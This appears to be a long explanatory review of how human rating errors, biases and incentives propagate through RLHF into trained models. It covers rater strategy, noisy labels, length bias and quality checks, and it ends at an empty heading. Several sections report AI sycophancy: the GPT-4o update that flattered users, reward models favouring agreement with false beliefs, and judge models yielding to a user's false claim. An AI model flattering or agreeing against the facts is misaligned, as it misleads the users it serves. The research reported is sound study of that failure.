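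A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI models judged code and logic problems, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit of a debate. Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. For it to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked far less often once a critic was involved. These judges were models, but people also tend to stop checking when they have an AI verdict to follow.

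Jain and colleagues looked for a form of help that avoids this. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for people. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

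The researchers then gave people the fact-checker's help with the difficult sentences. Raters relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation or confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations let them benefit from good evidence, and the AI's mistakes misled them less often. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people with this help judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly.

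As raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pointed them toward an answer made them less accurate. A developer who tests an AI assistant only on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has begun to reduce raters' accuracy.

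## Do raters change their answers because they know they are training an AI?

Raters who know all the facts may still choose differently because they know that a model will learn from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

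The study consisted of five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary by WashU, the researchers' university. The researchers told some people that their responses would train an AI to make offers, and told others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI held out for fairer offers.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. Each participant accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers classed offers of $3 or less as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people trained an AI that they expected to face in a later session, and 103 people were in a control group. The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did, but about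 as many of the fair ones.

These people may have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would make them better ones later, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two training groups. The published test results imply that training lowered average acceptance of unfair offers by about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two thirds in the second.

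Fairness cost players a few cents in the 2023 experiments, not "a few bucks", as WashU's summary puts it. Players received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. If all six offer amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer would earn 5 cents less on average than someone who accepted them all. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

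In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues also invited people to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. The researchers call this a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent or decided that low offers were unacceptable.

### Did people have a plan?

The researchers did not ask people about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people may not have been thinking about future consequences.

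Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, investigated this in three experiments by changing the AI's role. Instead of making offers, the AI would learn to respond to offers that the participants, or other people, made in a later session. Participants who wanted to make money should have accepted unfair offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that participants were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

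This is good evidence that people weren't trying to maximize their earnings. It is weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone could think carefully and decide that an AI should refuse unfair offers.

Other experiments suggest that the concern for fairness has limits. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, found that people who knew their choices would train an algorithm affecting later participants became more generous only if the algorithm might also harm them. Treiman's participants rejected unfair offers even when the AI they trained would face only other people. But these participants could return for another session, so they may have hoped that others would reject unfair offers for their benefit in turn.

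Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When each person's decisions counted for less, people chose more selfishly. This could matter for RLHF, where a rater may be one of thousands and have little reason to feel responsible for the model.

### A false answer or an answer to another question?

Someone can answer yes to "Would you accept $3 out of $10?" and no to "Should an AI offer people $3 out of $10?" without contradicting themselves. The choices people make while training an AI will therefore mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept, but they may be the better evidence if the developer wants an AI that treats people as they think it should.

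The same distinction applies to chatbots. A rater who shares a poem might enjoy a reply that calls it brilliant but choose an honest critique because they think chatbots shouldn't flatter people.

The results of the 2023 experiments also have a simpler possible explanation. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that an AI would learn from their responses, while the control group never saw it. The picture may have made them feel watched, and people tend to give more socially approved answers when they think others will see them. Showing the picture to some people without mentioning training would help separate its effect from the effect of knowing they are training an AI.

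A bargaining game is also quite different from most rating tasks. A rater who knows that a model will learn from their answer has no obvious reason to change their mind about which explanation of photosynthesis is clearer. The effect is more plausible for flattery, rude jokes or political slant, where people may enjoy one reply and approve of another. It could be stronger there than in the game, because raters lose nothing by choosing the more respectable reply. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group that their choices will train a model and the other half that their choices only determine which replies they receive themselves.

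### How good does the rater think the model is?

Raters may also consider what the model will be able to do after training. Suppose two clips show a car reaching its destination, one by a short road along a cliff and the other by a long, safe road. The short road is worth 10 points if the car arrives and −50 if it falls, while the long road is always worth 4. If q is the chance of falling, the short road is better only when:

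10 − 60q > 4

This holds when q is below 10%. A rater who thinks the car will fall 5% of the time should choose the short road, which is worth 7 points on average. But if the trained car actually falls 20% of the time, the short road is worth −2 points on average. The rater wanted the right thing and saw the clips correctly, but overestimated how well the trained car would avoid falling.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes these expectations in a model of how raters choose. The regret rule from the delivery game scores each move as if the vehicle will play perfectly afterwards. The paper's model instead scores each move based on how the rater expects the vehicle to play afterwards.

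To test whether expectations change choices, researchers showed people 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched no video. The people who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious average response than one from the good-driving group about two thirds of the time. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either.

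The crash may have changed what people expected of this car, or it may only have made them think about danger. Dandekar and colleagues favor the first explanation because people who had seen the crash also wrote less favorable comments about the car's skills. But people would probably write such comments after any crash, whether or not those opinions affected how they judged the later clips. Showing some people a crash by a different car would be a better test. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the videos could have affected confidence too.

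Raters who correctly expect an agent to make mistakes sometimes provide worse training data than raters who expect perfect play. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using choices from artificial raters. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored an average of −7.36 if the rater expected this and −8.45 if the rater expected perfect play. But when only a tenth of the moves were random, training worked better with the rater who expected perfect play (3.11 against 1.47).

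The same problem could arise with a chatbot when one reply gives a correct drug dose and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A rater who thinks the chatbot usually gets doses right might choose the first, while one who thinks it often gets them wrong might choose the second to discourage guessing. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the current model does before they choose. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer who hid the model's failures could steer the ratings.

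### Exaggerating to move the result

A rater who wants to influence a model has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters score, from 0 to 100, how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, and the developer uses the average. Their honest scores are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 70, which average 52. If the last rater says 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 58, which is closer to the 70 this rater wants.

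Using the median, the middle score, prevents this. The median is 50 whether the last rater says 70 or 100, and that rater could change it only by scoring below 50, which would move the result further from 70.

Comparisons limit exaggeration because a rater can only pick a side, but they don't prevent it. Someone with a mild preference for cautious replies might honestly choose them 60% of the time, which is a lead of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The same rater could report a lead of 2.94 by choosing them 95% of the time.

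*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to prevent raters from misreporting their preferences to influence the model. A training method is strategyproof if raters can never get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. The researchers prove that two existing methods for combining different raters' preferences are not strategyproof.

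They give an example with two raters for one of these methods, which picks the option with the highest total value to all raters. To make it concrete, suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and Reply B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, Reply A wins with a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for Reply B.

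The first rater can change the result by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy. A then appears to be worth 0 to this rater (0.5 − 0.5), so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

### The price of honest answers

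A strategyproof method, which removes all incentive to lie, can also give poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, or at most a fortieth with 40 raters.

The proof builds on a 1970s voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The results can be disastrous if every other rater wants the opposite, or if nobody likes either option. These are extreme cases, so they don't predict how a method would perform with ordinary raters.

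Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise method that almost removes raters' incentive to lie. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each feature of a reply. It then takes the median across raters for each feature, allows for uncertainty by assuming the least favorable plausible values, and chooses the model that does best under them. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

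The guarantee requires raters' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model and their values to be a weighted sum of known features. It also requires that the AI model can change the average level of any feature without affecting the others, which is unrealistic for many qualities of text, such as brevity and detail.

Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the possible loss compared with the best model is at most:

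√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. The first part comes from using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The second part comes from estimating each rater's values, and it grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

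A median also doesn't reflect a minority's strong feelings. If three raters give a feature weights of 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0. The first part of the bound relies on the median being close to the average when there are many raters, which may not be true if their weights are lopsided.

All of this is theory, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiment in which human raters exaggerated. But in 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. They did this through conversation, not ratings, but a public thumbs-up button could attract similar campaigns. Hired raters have less reason to exaggerate because they seldom know how others will vote and may never use the model. Participants in Treiman's 2025 study didn't act strategically even when it would have earned them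 money.

### Pay and checks

Hired raters have a more immediate reason to answer carelessly, because careful work can pay less. Suppose a developer pays $1 per comparison. A careful rater who takes six minutes on each and is right 85% of the time earns $10 an hour, while one who skims each in two minutes and is right 65% of the time earns $30.

The developer could hide questions with known answers among the tasks and deduct money for mistakes. If one task in ten is such a check, the careful rater gets one an hour and the skimmer gets three. With a deduction of F dollars per mistake, they earn on average:

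careful: 10 − 0.15F

skimming: 30 − 1.05F

Skimming pays better unless F is more than about $22. At that level, the careful rater would lose a third of their income to honest mistakes. Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed, but it gives raters a reason to work slowly, and a strict time limit to prevent this can lead them to skim again. Bonuses for accuracy don't always help either, as the experiment with emissions data showed.

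Checks can also reward the wrong answer. When no reference answer exists, a developer might pay raters for agreeing with each other. Suppose a nurse knows that the reassuring reply about the swollen calf is false but expects 70% of raters to choose it. If she is paid for matching a randomly chosen rater, she can expect to be paid 70% of the time for choosing the false reply and 30% of the time for choosing the accurate one. This gives her a reason to choose the false reply, and doing so would make the raters seem more reliable because they would agree more often.

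Even a check with an obvious answer can reject careful people. Dandekar and colleagues kept data from 146 of the 259 people in their driving study. To pass the check, people had to strongly prefer a car that drove normally over one that crashed or ran a red light, and say they were extremely confident. Someone who noticed the crash but reported slightly less confidence would fail. If paid raters learned about such a rule, they would have a reason to claim more certainty than they felt.

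### Shortcuts and respectable answers

Raters may also learn which answers create extra work, like the survey respondents who started answering "no" to avoid follow-up questions. Suppose a rater thinks 10 replies in 100 are harmful but has to write an unpaid explanation for each one they flag. If the rater doesn't flag the four mildest, the reward model will learn that such replies are acceptable. The developer could reduce this temptation by also asking for explanations of some unflagged replies, so that answering "not harmful" doesn't always save work.

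Asking raters to explain their choices in writing can also lead them to make choices that look good to an employer. A rater might find a sarcastic reply funnier but choose the polite one because it is easier to defend in writing. The explanation would sound sensible, so the developer would have no sign that the rater preferred the sarcastic one. Hiding raters' names from the people who read the explanations might help, but the developer would still need a way to link poor work to a rater.

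A rater can avoid the reading and writing by giving the task to a chatbot. Mercor found that some contractors used AI for their critiques, but this doesn't show how common the practice is. If the chatbot favors longer replies, it adds a systematic error that could reverse a majority. Raters who used the same chatbot would also usually agree with each other, so a check based on agreement could reward them for using it.

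## How much of the error in ratings reaches the trained model?

Ratings affect a chatbot's users only through the two later stages of RLHF, in which the developer fits a reward model to the ratings and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Random errors partly cancel out, but systematic errors persist through both stages, and the second stage can enlarge them.

### From a taste for length to longer answers

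Suppose raters judge answers by their quality, u, but also give a bonus, b, for every 100 words. They then choose as if each answer had this score:

r = u + b × length

The developer fits the reward model to raters' choices, which depend only on the sum of an answer's quality and what the raters' bias adds, so the model learns that sum. If a short answer is better than its rival by 0.5, raters who judged only quality would choose it 62% of the time. But if the rival is 200 words longer and each 100 words adds 0.3, the rival gains 0.6, which leaves the short answer 0.1 behind with only 47.5% of the votes. Collecting more votes would only make the developer more confident that the worse answer deserves the higher score.

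In the next stage, the developer looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the strength of this penalty as τ. The drift is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which means that reward − τ × ln(new / old) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

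new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the starting model writes the short and long answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the long answer's lead of 0.1 makes it e (about 2.7) times as likely as the short one. The trained model then writes the long answer 73% of the time, although only 52.5% of the votes favored it. If τ were 0.04, it would write the long answer 92% of the time. The table compares this bias with random error.

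| How raters vote | Votes for the better, shorter answer | Its lead in reward | How often the trained model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By quality | 62% | 0.50 | 99% |
| By quality, with 20% of votes flipped at random | 57% | 0.30 | 95% |
| By quality and length | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| By quality and length, with 20% of votes flipped at random | 48.5% | −0.06 | 35% |

*Invented numbers, with τ = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely.*

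Random flips shrink either answer's lead, so they weaken a bias as well as a real preference. Since only reward divided by τ matters, a developer could offset the shrinkage by lowering τ. But no value of τ will help the short answer once its lead is negative. Real training also stops before reaching this ideal balance, so the percentages show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

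### When random error keeps the order

Random flips in raters' votes leave the better answer ahead if they affect fewer than half the votes and are equally common for every pair of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a similar result for raters who misjudge how good each answer is. With unlimited data, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters if the misjudgments are independent and have the same distribution for every answer.

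That condition fails if some answers are harder to judge than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when the developer compares every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes against the other answers.

Suppose that without errors, Answer A would beat B with 69% of the votes and C with 90%, and B would beat C with 80%. A is so technical that raters flip 40% of the votes involving it. A still beats B with 54% and C with 58%, for an average of 56%. B gets 46% against A and 80% against C, for an average of 63%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though A beat both other answers and every error was random.

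Errors probably do vary in this way. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It also estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. Neither figure is easy to check, because there is no agreed set of correct answers.

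### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random error by adding it deliberately. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models of different sizes on them. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. With 30% flipped, it was still above 61%. The average gap between the scores the models gave to chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found reward models fairly robust to flipped labels on four datasets, though their predicted probabilities drifted toward 50%.

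Besides flattening the scores, flipping 30% of the labels raised the correlation between a reply's length and its reward from 0.16 to 0.29 in Wu's smaller model. Length may be easier to learn from noisy data than accuracy or clarity. If so, random labeling errors can make a reward model favor long answers.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selection helped. With half of them flipped, the labels contained no information and, as expected, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the model trained on those labels gave its own picks higher scores as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The original labels also contain errors, which this test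 can't detect.

When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gap in score, little of the signal was left, but flipping the 30% with the largest gap left most of it intact. Wu concludes that errors on close comparisons are especially harmful. But Wu flipped all of the selected comparisons, whereas raters who were guessing would get about half of them right.

Methods that skip the reward model may be more sensitive to rating errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that answers from models trained with direct preference optimization got worse quickly as the share of flipped labels grew.

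### One score for people who disagree

Raters can also disagree without anyone making an error. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which question the rater was answering. The reward model has to combine these choices into one score per answer, and again ranks the answers by Borda count.

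Consider again the woman who lost her job and received three replies, which explained unemployment benefits, consoled her or gave her a plan for tomorrow. Suppose the raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Benefits | Plan | Consolation |
| 25% | Plan | Consolation | Benefits |
| 20% | Consolation | Plan | Benefits |

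The reply about benefits beats each of the other two replies by 55% to 45%, so its Borda count is 55%. The plan gets 45% against the reply about benefits and 80% against the consolation, an average of 62.5%. The consolation averages 32.5%. The reward model therefore gives the plan the highest score, although most raters like the reply about benefits best.

That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the plan last. But if the developer had not collected votes on the consoling reply, the reply about benefits would have won by 55 to 45. So the order of two replies depends on which other replies the developer happened to include.

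Votes also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the rest. Mentioning it then raises the average value by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but answers that mention it lose the vote 80 to 20, so training would teach the chatbot to mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

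The researchers tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one, using prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched raters on helpfulness |
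|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Raters in the second half chose the less harmful reply because they were instructed to. After the developer mixed their answers with answers to a different question, the reward model scored the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time.

### Answers that grew longer

The clearest early evidence that a bias can grow during training concerns answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three datasets. One of them, WebGPT, contained human judgments of answers to questions, and raters had chosen the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72. Training lengthened the typical answer from 100 tokens (words or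 pieces of words) to 230.

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards within each group. On WebGPT, 2% of the gain remained. On the other two datasets, which didn't use hired raters, 27% and 53% remained. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing also discarded some data, which could explain part of the fall.

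They also replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while ordinary RLHF beat it in 58%. AI judges made these comparisons and may favor length themselves. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, so the judges weren't responding to length alone. These models are small and old, and developers have known about the problem for years, so the figures show how a bias toward length can reach a trained model but don't measure its effect in current chatbots.

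### Rewards for agreeing

Training can amplify a preference for agreement in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that light training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often if replies that agree have a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. The increase is small if the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief.

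Light training can make a model agree less even when most agreeing replies beat the correction. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies beat it with 55% of the vote, but the tenth is so bad that it gets only 5%. In log-odds, agreeing replies score on average 0.11 lower than the correction (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94), so light training would make the model agree less. Heavier training would make it agree more, because it would eliminate the bad reply and favor the other nine, which all score higher than the correction.

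Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies, while on the rest it made agreement less common. Because the experiment starts with reward models that are already trained, it doesn't show that raters caused them to favor agreement.

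### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

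A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 less than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 more on thumbs. If the developer multiplies the thumbs score by 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.2 higher overall, but with a multiplier of 1, the flattering reply leads by the same amount. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs contributed.

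OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Most offline tests looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' response. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, so it could reward the same flattery that training had rewarded. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the mistake on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT, went further in a comment that appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

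### Clicks from users and ratings from paid raters

The GPT-4o case is evidence about users' clicks, which differ from paid ratings. Paid raters follow instructions and usually judge replies to other people's prompts, whereas users judge replies to their own prompts, without instructions, and click only when they feel like it. A thumbs-up also applies to a single reply, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred another.

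Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will probably think a reply repeating it is right. They haven't tested this. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the replies, and traces the question to the researcher John Schulman.

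Clicks also have advantages. The user knows what the request meant, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to guess. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could reasonably use thumbs-down clicks to find failures while giving thumbs-up clicks little weight as a reward.

### Do AI judges inherit the errors?

An AI judge trained to predict human ratings is a reward model, so it will learn a bias that raters share in the same way. A judge can also end up with the bias if a developer uses human ratings only to choose between judges. Suppose the better answer is longer in 60 of 100 pairs, and raters choose it every time. In the other 40 pairs the better answer is shorter, and raters choose the longer one 24 times. A judge that always picks the better answer will match the raters on 76 pairs (60 + 16), while one that always picks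 the longer answer will match them on 84 (60 + 24). A developer who chooses the judge that agrees most with the raters will choose the one that picks by length.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid raters' biases. Whether an AI judge avoids them depends on where its standards come from, since most language models have learned from human ratings at some point. But AI judges don't have to share every human bias. In the test described earlier, one judge slightly disfavored padding.

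Language models used as judges can also have problems. Wu asked 15 models to choose between replies and then told them, wrongly, that they had picked the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the "user" instead said that the other reply was much better, the typical model agreed 91% of the time. This could be sycophancy learned from human feedback, but the experiment doesn't trace its origin. This tendency also matters less when a judge gives a single verdict that nobody disputes.

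### Why noisy ratings can still work

RLHF has clearly improved models despite these errors. For example, people strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, even though InstructGPT's raters often disagreed with each other. Amplification helps explain this, because even a slight preference for the better answer can be enough. In the first table, a 57% majority for the better answer became 95% of the trained model's output. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the reward models favored the better answer, which was to correct the user, on most questions.

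Evidence that cleaning the data helps is limited. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with, and training on the new labels produced a model with a higher win rate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest support from reward models improved accuracy on validation data. Both methods use a model to judge which human choices are wrong. If that model has learned to favor longer answers, these methods may reverse labels from raters who rightly chose a shorter one.

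Neither study selected raters by how consistently they answer, and no published study appears to show that doing so produces a better model. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering raters changed 18.6% of majority labels in PluriHarms, but the new labels aren't necessarily better. A developer could test whether selection helps by training one model on comparisons from the most consistent raters and another on the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen raters. People who had supplied none of the ratings could then judge the two models' answers, with enough time and information to check them.

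## How can faulty feedback be detected and corrected?

Developers seldom have raters judge the same comparison twice, but repeats are easy to add if planned before rating starts. Repeats can expose inconsistent ratings but miss other faults. For example, a rater who always clicks the reply on the left will pass every repeat that shows the replies in the same places.

### What each check can and can't reveal

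Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, chosen at random, to find unstable answers. At least 20 other items should come in between, and ideally the repeat should fall in a different session, so that raters don't answer from memory. A rater whose two answers differ may have had no preference, been torn between the replies or skimmed one of them, and the repeat doesn't show which.

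Showing a rater the same two replies again in swapped positions exposes a habit of favoring one position. The check misses habits based on the text itself, such as always picking the longer reply, because the rater will choose the same reply both times.

Rewording the question tests whether answers depend on the phrasing. For example, half the raters might see "Is this response helpful?" and the other half "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If the developer assigns the wordings at random, the test needs no extra ratings, but someone has to write the second version. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 pairs of wordings take two to four hours of skilled work. That leaves at most about 14 seconds to write each pair and confirm that both versions mean the same thing, which seems far too little. They also treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, but an insult can be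 harmful without being dangerous, so raters who answered those two questions differently might have read them carefully.

A developer can also show raters two copies of the same reply. Anyone who calls one copy "much better" probably wasn't reading. If the task doesn't allow ties, raters should choose each position about half the time, so 120 choices of the left-hand copy in 200 comparisons would suggest a habit of favoring the left. This check doesn't measure how well raters judge replies that differ, and it stops working once they learn to recognize the identical pairs.

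Items with known answers catch raters who skim or misunderstand the task. Surveys sometimes include instructions such as "Choose yellow below", but Eckman and colleagues had not seen these in labeling tasks. Labeling tasks more often mix in items whose correct labels are already known, without telling raters which ones they are. These items have to be clear-cut, so a rater can get them all right and still guess on close calls.

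Timing records can also reveal skimming. At 250 words a minute, the thousand or so words in a typical NVIDIA comparison take about four minutes to read, so a rater who finishes in 30 seconds can't have read them all. A long time doesn't show that the rater read carefully, since they may have taken a break. Eckman and colleagues report that when survey respondents who rushed were asked to slow down, they did, and it didn't make them quit. They also warn that recording details such as mouse movements raises privacy concerns.

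None of these checks shows what raters think the question means. To find out, survey designers interview people who think aloud as they answer, and they may spend months revising a questionnaire before launching it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters. A sample that small can reveal that someone takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", but measuring how common this reading is requires a larger comparison, such as the test for differential item functioning described earlier.

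Controlled rewrites, described earlier, test only the features that someone thought of, and they don't show whether raters were wrong to care about them.

The woman with the swollen calf could pass almost all these checks and still choose the false reply. Exposing her mistake would require a question about blood clots with a known answer, a doctor's judgment, or a second rating after she learned the outcome.

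### What 200 repeats can measure

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 comparisons at 50 cents each, the price in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, and adds 200 repeats. The repeats cost $100, or 2% of the original $5,000. If raters choose the same reply in 160 of the 200 repeats, the agreement rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

The true rate is therefore plausibly between about 74.5% and 85.5%. Under the earlier formula for repeated answers, each answer would then match the rater's settled view between 85% and 92% of the time. That range is narrow enough for a developer to judge whether instability is a serious problem.

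This calculation treats the 200 repeats as independent, but repeats from one rater tend to resemble each other because some people are steadier than others. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of repeats per rater, and ρ measures how similar each rater's results are to one another, from 0 (no more similar than results from different raters) to 1 (identical). The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1, which would mean that agreement rates vary across raters with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

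| Raters | Repeats per rater | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | ±5.5 points |
| 50 | 4 | 1.3 | ±6.3 points |
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | ±9.4 points |
| 5 | 40 | 4.9 | ±12.3 points |

The wider margins apply when the raters are a sample from a larger workforce. If the same ten people made all 10,000 comparisons in equal shares, the repeated comparisons would cover everyone who contributed, and the margin for that dataset would again be about 5.5 points.

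Raters can also give similar ratings because they work for the same company under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose 0.1 for illustration, and they point out that nobody has directly measured ρ for RLHF raters.

Spreading the repeats over many raters gives the best overall estimate but leaves too few per person to judge individuals well. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater for judging individuals. With 50 raters, that means 750 to 1,000 repeats, or up to 10% of the budget. Even with 20 repeats, one person's agreement rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

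### Separating a position habit from instability

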